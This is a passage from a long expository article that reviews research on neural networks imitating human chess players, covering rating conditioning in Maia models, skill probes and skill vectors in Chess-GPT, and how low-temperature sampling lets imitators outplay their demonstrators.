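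The remaining 73% of positions are harder to interpret, partly because the test is strict. Nine ratings give eight steps, and a position fails if there is a dip at any of them, however small. If each step had an independent 85% chance of going up, 27% of positions would pass. For the original Maia, a pass rate of 1% corresponds to about 56% per step, not much better than chance. The steps are not independent, but the calculation suggests that Maia-2 may go the right way far more often than 27% implies.

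In other positions there is no reason for the probability to rise. Nearly everyone recaptures a queen, so the probability starts close to 100% and has almost no room to increase. There may also be several good moves, with the engine only slightly preferring one. For example, as ratings rise, players answer 1.e4 less often with 1...e5 and more often with the Sicilian. If the engine slightly favoured 1...e5, these players would appear to get worse as they improved.

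People can also find a good move for a bad reason. A beginner may take a pawn because it is there, an intermediate player may decline it for fear of a trap, and a master may work out that the trap fails and take it. In that position, the probability of taking the pawn falls and then rises with rating, and a network that smoothed out the dip would be less accurate.

Finally, some of the 73% must be plain errors by Maia-2. Separating these from the rest would require the same test on human players, using positions that many people at each rating have faced. The test would need many games, because even with 1,000 players per band, a share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, enough to reverse a small change between bands. Tang and colleagues give no human figure, so it isn't clear whether a perfect imitator would score above or below 27%.

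Averages are less affected by these problems. When Tang and colleagues had an engine grade Maia-2's predicted moves in randomly chosen positions, the blunder rate and average error fell smoothly as the rating rose. I think the most significant fact is that Maia-2 started with an unordered table of rating bands. Its training loss never compares predictions for the same position at two ratings, so the network learned the order from the data, helped by a design in which all bands share one description of the board.

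### Putting ratings on a line

Maia-3, the most accurate of the Maia models, does not have to discover the order. *Chessformer* describes how it represents any rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, a weak one for a rating of 0 and a strong one for 5000:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

The blend for a 1500-rated player is 70% weak vector and 30% strong vector, and the blend for a 2500-rated player is half of each. All human ratings lie between the two ends of the scale, and every training game adjusts the same two vectors. The network attaches both players' blends to each of the 64 squares.

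This puts the ratings in order at the input but doesn't guarantee that predicted play will improve steadily as the rating rises, because later layers can transform the blend in complicated ways. *Chessformer* tests accuracy at different ratings but not coherence.

Maia-3 is much more accurate than Maia-2. Its largest version, with 79 million parameters, matches 57.1% of moves on the same blitz test where Maia-2 matches 52.0%. A version with only 5 million parameters reaches 55.4%. Much of the improvement comes from a design better suited to the geometry of chess, and some comes from giving Maia-3 the seven previous positions. Without those positions, the 5-million-parameter version drops to 54.0%.

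Those earlier positions help most with low-rated players, even though the network already has their ratings. *Chessformer* suggests that the history provides information about the player. The history could also reveal a plan in progress, so the gain alone does not prove that Maia-3 estimates anything about the player beyond the rating.

A larger network, by contrast, improves predictions most for strong players. For weaker players, accuracy levels off at around 50%, and adding parameters barely raises it. *Chessformer* attributes this to two kinds of uncertainty. Weak players choose simple moves but do so erratically, which leaves little for a better model to learn. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a network that can detect more of what they see in a position. A rating of 2500 therefore specifies the kind of move to look for, but the network still has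 to find it.

### Separate networks again

*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) tests whether accurate imitation requires a network that represents all levels of skill together, as the progress from Maia to Maia-3 might suggest. It returns to one network per rating band, with fourteen bands from below 1000 to above 2200. Each network has about 9 million parameters. Johnson compared them with Maia-2 and Maia-3 on 4.8 million blitz positions from April 2026, one from each game.

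ChessMimic matched 56.2% of the moves and Maia-2 matched 52.6%. Four of the bands show the pattern, again in percentages of moves matched:

| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 5 million parameters | ChessMimic | Maia-3, 23 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1000 | 47.8 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.2 |
| 1400–1500 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| 1800–1900 | 53.9 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 58.1 |
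| Above 2200 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 61.1 |

In every band, ChessMimic beat Maia-2 and scored between the two smaller versions of Maia-3. Its size is also between theirs. It did slightly better than one would expect of a Maia-3 with 9 million parameters in the low and middle bands, but slightly worse above 2200.

Sharing across skill levels may still be useful. Johnson trained only one of the fourteen move-predicting networks from scratch, on players rated 1800 to 1900. The other thirteen started as copies of it and then trained on their own rating bands for only one or two passes through the data. A network that imitates beginners therefore learned most of its chess from much better players. Each network also receives the player's exact rating, although this can vary by only 100 points in most bands.

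The lead over Maia-2 may also have other causes. ChessMimic uses the last twelve moves, counting both players', and the time on the player's clock, while Maia-2 uses neither. It was also trained on more recent games with a different loss function. Johnson did not train the obvious control, a single ChessMimic for all ratings, and says that the lead therefore can't be credited to any one factor. The comparison with Maia-3 is fairer because Maia-3 also uses the recent history, but the designs still differ.

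The results show that high accuracy doesn't require one network to represent all ratings at once. The fourteen networks need to encode much of the same chess knowledge, but they don't need a common scale of skill because the user chooses the network for the right rating band before the game begins.

Networks trained separately on different rating bands can still form a fairly orderly scale of overall skill. Johnson gave all fourteen the same 74,424 puzzles, each with a single correct move. The share solved rose at every step, from 52.6% for the network trained on players below 1000 to 76.5% for the one trained on players above 2200. Maia-2, set to the corresponding ratings, rose only from 63.7% to 66.1% and stopped improving in the middle of the range. A unified network can therefore make smoother predictions and still reproduce much less of the difference between beginners and experts. But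 the separate networks' steady rise is a weaker result than passing the coherence test, because an average over thousands of puzzles can rise steadily even if the networks disagree erratically on individual ones.

Games by players of other strengths can also help an imitator with something that has little to do with skill, such as keeping track of the pieces. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, trained a network on written moves, preceded by a marker for the rating. The network never sees the board, so it has to track the pieces itself. They trained a second network mostly on games by very strong players. On games from all levels, its accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 46.5% for the first network, and its rate of illegal moves was 2.49%, compared with 1.06%.

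Some of the drop in accuracy is expected, because the second network had to predict weak players after learning mainly from strong ones. That doesn't explain the illegal moves. Li and Jiang argue that weak players create unusual positions, which give the network practice in tracking the pieces. Results from linear probes support this explanation. In ordinary positions, the probes identified about 97.5% of squares correctly in both networks. In unusual positions, they identified 92.8% correctly in the network trained on everyone and 91.5% in the network trained mainly on strong players.

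Maia and ChessMimic receive the board directly, so they need less of this practice. But the experiment shows that training on all players' games can improve an imitator of masters simply by teaching it the game.

### Skill in words, and labels for other things

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) replaces the numerical input with an English description, which can mention the players' ratings and titles, the opening and the speed of the game. The system adds a branch to a strong Leela network, whose weights stay unchanged. A language model encodes the description, and the branch uses the encoding to correct Leela's activations layer by layer. The corrections begin at zero, so the system plays exactly like Leela before training. Training adjusts the branch so that it turns Leela's preferred moves into those of the players described.

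On a blitz test, UniMaia matches 55.5% of human moves, Maia-2 matches 52.3% and the unmodified Leela network matches 41.3%. Most of UniMaia's 14-point gain over Leela must come from predicting human moves in general, which Leela was not designed to do.

Siu and Istead then varied the rating in the description while keeping the position fixed. The probabilities of the leading moves shifted gradually, with some local fluctuations, even though the prompt gives the rating as text and not as a quantity. The training games contained no ratings under 600, and at ratings far below that, the predictions drifted back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead think the predictions reflect Leela's own preferences where the branch has had little training. If UniMaia had fully learned that lower numbers mean weaker play, its predictions would have kept getting weaker. Its rating scale seems to hold only within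 the range covered by the training games.

Small changes in a prompt's phrasing or formatting can also noticeably change the predicted moves, especially when the prompt is unusual. Some of what looks like a response to skill may therefore be a response to how the prompt describes it.

Go players have a similar tool. Since 2024, KataGo, an open-source Go engine, has offered a network trained on human games. The user can choose an amateur rank, from 20 kyu, which is close to a beginner, up to 9 dan. The network can also imitate amateurs from before or after AlphaZero changed how people open the game, and professionals from a chosen year as far back as 1800.

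Two amateurs of the same rank may open differently because one learned the game ten years later, and the network can reproduce this difference from its era setting. The network uses the year in much the same way as the rank, even though the year doesn't measure skill. So if an imitator changes its moves when a label such as a chess rating changes, that is weak evidence that it represents skill in particular. The orderly improvement in Maia-2's predictions is better evidence, because a set of unrelated habits would not produce it.

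### What the rating is worth

None of these papers reports how much accuracy an imitator loses when it has no rating at all. *Chessformer* removes the history, changes how the network encodes the squares and varies the network's size, but always supplies the ratings. Tang and colleagues test a version of Maia-2 without the special attention blocks, and accuracy falls from 52.74% to 51.75%. That version still receives both ratings, joined directly to the board features, so the drop comes from changing how the ratings enter the network, not from removing them.

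The results table for the original Maia gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the player's rating helps. Compared with using Maia 1500 for everyone, choosing among the three networks by rating gains 0.69 points for players below 1600, nothing for the middle group and 2.44 points for players at 2000 and above. The average gain across the three groups is 1.04 points, but the average across all positions is only about half a point, because few of the test positions come from the strongest group.

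This estimate could be too low or too high. Choosing among all nine networks would fit the players more closely and might gain more. But a network trained on every band without ratings would probably do better than Maia 1500, because its training data would be more varied and it could use information about the players contained in the position.

A rating can improve move-matching accuracy only where it changes the top prediction, so the gain can be as small as around one point even though the rating is an important fact about a player. Suppose the rating changes the top prediction in 10% of positions, and that in those positions the new choice is 10 percentage points more popular among the players concerned than the old one. The total gain is then 10% of 10 points, or one point. Maia-2's top prediction changes in at most 22% of positions even when the player's rating changes drastically,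 so there is little room for a larger gain. A comparison in bits would be a better measure of what the rating contributes, because it would also include changes in the probabilities of the other moves.

A false rating lowers accuracy far more than a missing one. For the strongest group, using Maia 1500 instead of Maia 1900 lowers accuracy by 2.44 points, while using Maia 1100 lowers it by 7.35. The shuffling check described earlier gives many players a badly wrong rating, so the resulting drop in accuracy will exaggerate how much an imitator gains from being given the right one.

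## Inferring a player's skill from the moves alone

An imitator that is never given a player's rating can still adjust to the player's strength if it estimates that strength from the earlier moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such an estimate inside two small language models called Chess-GPT, one with 16 layers and 50 million parameters and the other with 8 layers and 25 million. Both learned from the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time, and were given no ratings, rules or board positions.

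More than 99% of each model's moves are legal. Against Stockfish at its lowest setting, level 0, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller 46%, with draws counting as half a win. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), level 0 can still look far ahead, but it often picks an inferior move at random. Its rating is about 1300. In a sample of 100 of Chess-GPT's games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it did not get these results by replaying games from memory.

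### Reading a rating from the activations

Karvonen first used linear probes to check whether Chess-GPT keeps track of the pieces. On 10,000 new games, the best probe correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for probes on networks with random weights.

Skill was harder to find. The first probe predicted White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, since the opening moves reveal little about a player. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, and it is hard to tell a 1700 player from a 1900 player from one game.

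Karvonen therefore gave the probe an easier task, separating players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with 69.3% and 70.2% on untrained networks of the same sizes. A network with random weights still preserves some information about the text, so a probe can pick up crude clues, such as how often captures occur. Training raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points over the untrained networks.

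This is good evidence that the activations distinguish clearly weak play from clearly strong play. It isn't evidence that they represent skill on a fine scale, because the task left out players rated between 1550 and 2050, who are most of the players. It also doesn't show that Chess-GPT keeps a separate estimate for each player. Lichess usually pairs people of similar strength, so a probe for White's rating could succeed by using Black's moves. A single estimate of the game's general level would help Chess-GPT predict both players' moves.

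The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, and the board probe at an earlier one. Karvonen suggests that the model estimates the players' skill in parallel with computing the board and some candidate moves, then uses the skill estimate to help select a move. But probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in later layers, and nobody has explained why, so the layer at which the skill probe peaked is weak evidence for this account.

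### Building and adding the skill vector

To find out whether the model uses this information, Karvonen changed it and measured the effect on play. At each layer, Chess-GPT holds its intermediate results in a list of 512 numbers. Karvonen recorded these lists in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, averaged each set, and subtracted the weak average from the strong one. The difference is the skill vector, v. During play, the activations x at several layers become

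x′ = x + αv.

A positive α shifts the activations towards those of strong games, and a negative α towards those of weak games. The same vector is added at every character, whatever the board position, so it cannot encode which move to play in a particular position.

A second version of the vector came from the probe, by subtracting its weights for "weak" from its weights for "strong". This worked too, though less well. If α was too large, the model produced illegal moves and eventually random characters, so Karvonen required more than 98% of moves to remain legal and reported the best settings found. These are the scores against Stockfish level 0, in percent, over 5,000 games for each entry:

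| Model and start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves first | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves first | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

In games with a normal start, adding the vector raises the larger model's rating by about 23 points by the Elo formula, while subtracting it lowers the rating by about 490. Karvonen attributes the small gain to the training data, in which the average rating is 1690. That is above the model's own level, so in a normal game Chess-GPT is already predicting the moves of players it can't quite match.

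The large loss in playing strength is limited evidence, because many ways of disturbing a network make it play worse. It would be stronger evidence if the weakened Chess-GPT, unlike weakened versions of Stockfish, made the same mistakes as weak human players. Karvonen measured only game results, so we don't know whether it does.

### Twenty random moves

The lower half of the table covers games in which the two programs took over after 20 random moves. The larger model's score fell from 70% to 17%, a loss of about 420 rating points. This suggests that Chess-GPT had learned the patterns of ordinary games and could not play well without them.

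*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, the blog post that preceded the paper, gives a different explanation. Players who open with random-looking moves are probably weak, so a good predictor should predict more weak moves, much as the early language model GPT-3 answered nonsense questions with nonsense. Two results fit this explanation. The probe classified the players as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 such games, and the skill vector raised the larger model's score from 17% to 43%.

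An ideal imitator would behave in the same way. In the earlier example with two kinds of player, ten errors in a row divide the odds that a player is strong by almost ten million. The player would then need 28 right moves in a row to restore the original odds, and many games end before that.

With the vector, the larger model regained about 230 of its 420 lost rating points, and the smaller regained about 155 of 290. Karvonen suggests that the larger model gained more because it has more hidden ability. As a share of what they had lost, however, the models regained almost the same amount, 54% or 55%. The blog post leaves open whether the remaining loss reflects real difficulty with strange positions or the crudeness of the vector.

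### Other explanations for the collapse

Random openings might make results more even, for instance by leaving one side a rook down by chance. If so, even a fully restored Chess-GPT would score close to 50%, and 43% would be an almost complete recovery. Karvonen tested this possibility, which a reader had raised, by having Stockfish play against itself at different levels, with 5,000 games for each condition. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start, 72.8% after 20 random moves, and 67.5% after 40.

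So 20 random moves don't even out the results between engines, and a full recovery would have meant a score near 70%. The stronger engine played White in every game, which may have helped it in the random positions. The test also can't measure how hard these positions are for an imitator, because Stockfish searches ahead from whatever position it is given and doesn't need to have seen anything similar.

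#### Unfamiliar positions

An imitator with no players to model would show how much unfamiliarity alone weakens play. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network close to this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. It has 270 million parameters and learned to predict the moves Stockfish would choose, given only the current board. It sees no earlier moves from which to infer that a player is weak, and it had no weak players to imitate in training.

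They tested it in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. In a tournament against Stockfish levels 0 to 4, the network finished third of six in normal chess and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to the five engines was about 240 points lower in Chess960. That drop exceeds the roughly 190 points that the skill vector failed to restore in the larger Chess-GPT, so unfamiliar positions could plausibly account for that entire shortfall.

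The comparison is rough. A strong engine played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, which makes those positions more orderly than the ones that follow random moves. When Mészáros and colleagues let the network play on Lichess, its ratings were about the same in both games, 1550 in normal chess and 1571 in Chess960. The researchers suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so Chess960 may have weakened their play as much as the network's.

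Unfamiliarity explains the recovery less well. The skill vector contains no information about where the pieces are, so it couldn't have helped if Chess-GPT had been unable to find better moves in these positions. At least half of the lost strength was therefore still available to the model. Jiao and colleagues found that Maia-2 similarly encodes chess concepts almost equally well at every rating setting but uses them differently depending on the setting.

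#### A probe that reads the position

The probe's classification of the random games is weaker evidence than the 99.4% figure suggests. Karvonen trained the probe on human games, and it has to put every game in one of two categories, even a game unlike any it was trained on. Weak players' games probably contain more undefended pieces and exposed kings, and random moves produce plenty of both. A probe that measured only how disorderly a position is could classify human games accurately and still label nearly all the random ones as weak.

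The test described earlier, which compares two games that reach the same position, one through good moves and the other through bad moves, would separate disorder from skill. Another test would start games with random moves by Black and sensible moves by White. If Chess-GPT tracks the players separately, Black's random moves should affect the probe for White's rating much less. Karvonen's paper reports neither test.

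Later work on Chess-GPT shows that an internal signal can be accurate in ordinary games and still track the wrong thing. Chess notation marks check with a plus sign, which is redundant because the position already determines whether a king is under attack. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg examined 30 features of the smaller model's activations that earlier researchers had found to be excellent detectors of check. When they deleted the plus sign from the game record, almost none of these features responded, and the model's probability of making a legal move fell from nearly 100% to about 60%.

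Yusuf's *Checking out models* reports a follow-up by a team at ARBOx3, a research training programme in Oxford. The team found a similar drop, from 99.3% to 57.6%. Further training on 10,000 games without plus signs raised the figure to 92.2%. Chess-GPT could evidently learn to detect most checks from the position, but its original training had hardly required it to.

Neither project tested the skill probe or the skill vector, but their results make the unfamiliarity explanation more credible, because deleting one redundant character did serious damage even though the record contained no bad moves. The results are also a reason to examine what the skill probe responds to. If its accuracy depends partly on habits of notation, such as how often plus signs appear, random openings could change its output for reasons unrelated to skill.

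#### A vector that helps in another way

Strong and weak players' games differ in more than skill. Strong players use different openings, and the material in their games is probably closer to even by turn 25. The skill vector combines all these average differences. After a random opening, it might help by shifting the activations back towards those of orderly games, where the network works well, without changing any estimate of the players' strength.

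Karvonen reports no control with random vectors of the same size. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which also adds concept vectors to a chess network, compares them with 50 random vectors and chooses the strength of each in the same way. Such a control matters because trying many settings and keeping the best can make even a useless vector appear to help a little. This selection effect could not easily produce Karvonen's rise from 17% to 43%, but it may account for part of the three-point gain from a normal start.

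Even random vectors may be too weak a control. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines a chess network's direction for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. Adding a direction for a broader, related concept changed the network's evaluations more than adding the pin direction did, although the two directions were nearly at right angles. The network's recommended move rarely changed. For Chess-GPT, a more demanding control would be a vector for the difference between orderly and disorderly positions among players of the same rating. If that vector restored as much strength as the skill vector, the restored strength would not be evidence about skill.

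A more direct test would measure how well Chess-GPT predicts moves in ordinary human games, rather than how well it plays. If the vector represents the player's skill, adding it should improve predictions for players rated above 2050 and worsen them for players rated below 1550, and subtracting it should do the reverse. A vector that only improved or damaged the network's processing in general would not produce this pattern.

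Until someone runs such tests, the recovery shows only that Chess-GPT plays well below its ability after a random opening. The most likely reason is that it infers that the players are weak, since this would also explain the probe's result and is what good prediction requires. But the experiments don't rule out that the network instead responds to disorder on the board, having learned that disorder usually precedes bad moves.

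### An imitator's own mistakes as evidence

In the random-opening experiment, the bad moves were random rather than chosen by the imitator. In a normal game, the imitator's own mistakes become part of the move history, so one error makes the next more likely (the feedback loop described earlier).

Ortega and colleagues, who gave the earlier two-box example, also show how such a loop develops over time. An expert repeatedly chooses among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which is best, and treats its own past choices as the expert's, tends to repeat them and often settles on a bad machine. If it counts only the payouts as evidence, it keeps trying other machines and usually finds the best one.

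An imitator in chess has nothing like the payouts to correct its estimate of skill. As the two-type example showed, the loop still does no harm on average if the imitator can play as well as the people it predicts. If it cannot, the loop can push its estimate of skill too low. In that example, an error shifts the odds more than a right move does, so the odds of a strong player hold steady only if about 73% of moves are right. Suppose an imitator finds the right move only 60% of the time, even when it is predicting a strong player. The odds it gives to a strong player will fall as the game goes on, and it will end up playing like the weak player, who is right 50% of the time, even though it could have managed 60%.

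Chess-GPT could be vulnerable to this, since its training games have an average rating of 1690 and its own strength is about 1500 according to the blog post, though on a different scale. But the skill vector raised the larger model's score from a normal start by only three points, and the smaller model's by five. If the vector does raise the estimate of skill, the loop must lower Chess-GPT's score only slightly in ordinary games.

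It is hard to teach an imitator not to treat its own moves as evidence. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the imitator acts first, and an expert then shows it the right action for that situation. Recorded games can't provide this correction, because they no longer apply once the imitator chooses a different move. Ortega and colleagues describe learning the correct behaviour from recordings alone as an open problem, and they expect the same difficulty in language models, whose own words become part of the text they continue.

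Supplying a rating is a simpler solution for chess. When the player's skill is known, an imitator's own moves provide no further evidence about it, so a blunder by a rating-conditioned imitator need not lower the level of its later moves. Maia-3 is a partial exception because it also receives recent positions, which it could use to revise its estimate of the player's skill. *Chessformer* reports that 31 earlier positions improve Maia-3's predictions no more than seven do, which is some evidence that it does little of this. If it used the earlier positions mainly to estimate skill, a longer record should have helped more.

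### Is skill one number?

Chess-GPT's skill vector is a single direction, just as a chess rating is a single number. The single direction follows from the method, since subtracting one average from another always gives one direction, however many separate abilities distinguish the two groups. Karvonen's observation that the vector works throughout the game is more informative, because the vector comes only from turns 25 to 35. Whatever it changes in the middle of the game also matters in the opening and the endgame.

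*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) represents each chess player as a vector. Blending a weaker player's vector with a stronger player's produces intermediate artificial players, whose win rate rises roughly linearly with the stronger player's share. Moving a vector in other directions changes particular traits, such as how well the player uses a pair of bishops, with only modest effects on other traits. Strength therefore behaves much like a single quantity along the line between two players, but players also differ in ways this line doesn't capture.

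Chess records contain no separate measurements of a player's abilities, but researchers have collected such measurements for racing drivers. Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*, recorded 1,545 laps by 95 people in a driving simulator. With professional coaches' help, they divided driving into six subskills: car handling, gaze direction, knowledge of technique, use of the controls, physical ability and perception. They measured each subskill roughly, using special drills and tests.

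Their system, called SAIL, learns one list of numbers for each driver and uses it for all of that driver's laps. This separates skill, which lasts, from performance on a given lap, which varies with fatigue and risk-taking. The list has a block for each subskill. From it, a network computes how to blend expert and novice driving:

predicted lap = α × expert lap + (1 − α) × novice lap,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and can change from one point on the track to the next. The formula resembles the one Beliaev and colleagues use for expertise, with typical novice driving in place of random choices. To make each block correspond to its own subskill, training sometimes gives one driver another driver's block. The predicted lap must then reflect the other driver's measured ability in that subskill.

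A driver's position on a line from the average novice to the average expert summarizes much of what SAIL learns. Schrum and colleagues placed 22 drivers on this line, and a professional coach rated the same drivers independently. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94.

The full list was more useful for predicting what an instructor would tell a driver. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, a model with no information about the driver's skill scored 0.541. Adding recent lap times raised the score to 0.573, and adding SAIL's list instead raised it to 0.595. Lap times therefore gave about 60% of the improvement that the list gave. The rest may come from having several numbers, but lap time is also a noisy measure of skill, and a better single number might have given more of the improvement. Schrum and colleagues did not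 test SAIL's own single-number score in this task.

The six subskills also came from the coaches, not the data. When Schrum and colleagues left out the swaps between drivers, SAIL predicted laps on familiar tracks just as accurately, but its blocks matched their intended subskills much less well. The network therefore didn't need to keep the subskills apart to predict accurately. Chess-GPT was trained on prediction alone, so it could respond correctly to someone who opens well and plays endgames badly without storing estimates of the two skills that a probe could easily separate.

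## Playing better than every demonstrator by always choosing the likeliest move

Zhang and colleagues found that an imitator trained only on games between players rated below 1000 can play at about 1500 when its temperature is lowered almost to 0. By the Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead is expected to score about 95%, so this imitator would rarely lose to anyone it learned from. They attribute the gain to something like a vote among those players. Their explanation assumes that the imitator has learned only the average policy, so it doesn't require the network to distinguish good players from bad ones.

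### Why sampling cannot beat the best player

Zhang and colleagues give every move in every position a reward, such as the chance of winning after it. A player's score, R, is the average reward of that player's moves over a set of test positions. The imitator exceeds its demonstrators, or "transcends" them in the researchers' term, if

R(imitator) > max R(demonstrator i), taken over all demonstrators.

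It has to beat the best demonstrator, so beating the average one is not enough.

Suppose there are k demonstrators, each equally likely to have supplied the move in any position, and the imitator has learned their pooled frequencies perfectly. At a temperature of 1 it draws its moves from those frequencies. This amounts to picking a demonstrator at random and playing whatever that person would play, so

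R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k,

and an average can't be larger than its largest member. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the imitator finds it 40% of the time.

The proof covers single decisions, but a chess game is a long series of them. Suppose a game has two critical positions, one in the opening and one in the endgame, and an error in either one loses. Anna always goes wrong in the opening and Boris always goes wrong in the endgame, so both lose every game. An imitator that samples from their pooled moves gets each position right half the time, and both right in a quarter of its games. Its average reward per position is one half, the same as theirs, as the proof requires, but it wins some games. Sampling at a temperature of 1 could therefore, in principle, produce a higher rating than any demonstrator's, although it did not in the chess experiments.

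### Scattered errors and popular traps

Lowering the temperature makes the imitator play the demonstrators' most common move more often. Whether this helps depends on how the demonstrators' errors are distributed, as two invented positions show. In the first, 40% of the demonstrators choose the best move and three different errors attract 20% each. In the second, 35% choose the best move, 45% choose the same wrong move and 20% play something else. The table gives the imitator's chance of playing the best move.

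| Temperature | Scattered errors | Popular trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 34% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

When errors are scattered, most demonstrators choose a wrong move, but they choose different ones, so the best move is still the most common. With the trap, a wrong move is the most common, so always choosing the likeliest move does worse than copying a demonstrator picked at random.

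If the demonstrators are equally good and all errors are equally serious, the vote gains 60 percentage points over them in each position with scattered errors and loses 35 points in each position with a trap. It does better than the demonstrators overall if scattered errors account for more than 37% of these positions. A trap that loses the queen would raise that threshold.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general condition. Some temperature exists below which the imitator always exceeds its demonstrators if, and only if, the imitator that always picks the likeliest move does so. (Their formula for temperature exponentiates the probabilities themselves, so at a setting of 1 it would turn the 40% above into 29%. The two formulas agree near 0, which is all the proof needs.)

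The condition doesn't establish how common traps are in real games. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, provides some evidence. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where it can be captured, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than 25% of the time. In those cases the mistake is the move Maia rates likeliest, so a vote would not remove it. In the other cases Maia rates a different move likeliest, but that move may also be a mistake.

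They also give a position in which a pawn move, ...b6, is tempting but wrong. The Maia networks predict that people play it until they reach a rating of about 1500. Pooling the moves of any number of players below that level would not remove the error. Non-experts often share misconceptions, as Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, so a majority vote is not reliable in general.

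### A crowd of one, and a crowd of specialists

Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can outplay its demonstrator even when it learns from only one. Their demonstrator plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any legal move at random. With 30 legal moves and ρ = 80%, this player chooses the best move 22.7% of the time and each of the others 2.7% of the time. The best move is still the most likely, so an imitator trained on this player's games plays perfectly at a temperature near 0.

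A commenter on a LessWrong post about Zhang and colleagues' paper points out that much simpler methods can also outperform the people they imitate. A linear regression often outperforms experts even when it is fitted to predict those experts' judgments, because it picks up what an expert does consistently and leaves out the variation from case to case.

Another of the proofs assumes that each demonstrator is a specialist who plays perfectly in one kind of position and moves at random in all the others. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move gets 10% of the pooled probability from the one who knows it and 3% from the nine who are guessing, while every other move gets only 3%. An imitator that always chooses the likeliest move therefore plays perfectly in every kind of position and outplays every specialist.

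This result depends heavily on the guesses being random. If each of the nine guessers played the same tempting error just 15% of the time, that error would have 13.5% of the pooled probability, more than the best move's 12.6%.

Variety among the demonstrators can also remove habitual errors. Suppose two players each find the best move 40% of the time, but one otherwise grabs a pawn and the other otherwise retreats a knight. An imitator trained on either player alone, always choosing the likeliest move, would repeat that player's error every time. Trained equally on both, it would choose the best move, which has a 40% share compared with 30% for each error.

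Zhang and colleagues connect this to older work on combining programs. In Go, for example, researchers have found that a varied team of programs voting on each move can beat a uniform team of stronger programs.

### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on Lichess games from January to October 2023. The networks, named ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500, learned only from games in which both players were rated below the number in the name. Each has 50 million parameters in 16 layers, like the larger Chess-GPT model, whose training code the team adapted. The networks are unrelated to *Chessformer*, the later work that introduced Maia-3.

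To rate the networks, Zhang and colleagues first had to rate Stockfish's adjustable levels, because these did not have suitable Lichess ratings. They had levels 1, 3 and 5 play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, giving Stockfish a tenth of a second per move. The levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error between 45 and 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

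A network lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the five attempts are nearly always identical, so a single illegal choice usually loses the game. The networks did better at low temperatures despite this disadvantage.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for ChessFormer 1000. Both exceeded their rating caps only at low temperatures, and ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues describe ChessFormer 1500's rating as similar to that of the players in its data.

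To find where the improvement came from, they then recorded 100 games in which ChessFormer 1000, at a temperature of 0.001, played Stockfish level 1. In each position, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same network at a temperature of 1 and had full-strength Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. They repeated the comparison for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Engine's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
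| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.80% | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature from the highest of these values to the lowest produces an average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move. Zhang and colleagues report that this comes mostly from relatively large gains in a few positions, some above five points. A five-point gain could mean that the network no longer has a 10% chance of playing a move that lowers its chance of winning by 50 percentage points.

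This pattern fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they make one serious mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a black rook stands between Black's queen and the piece attacking it. Only one rook move avoids heavy losses. As the temperature falls, the network's choice settles on that move.

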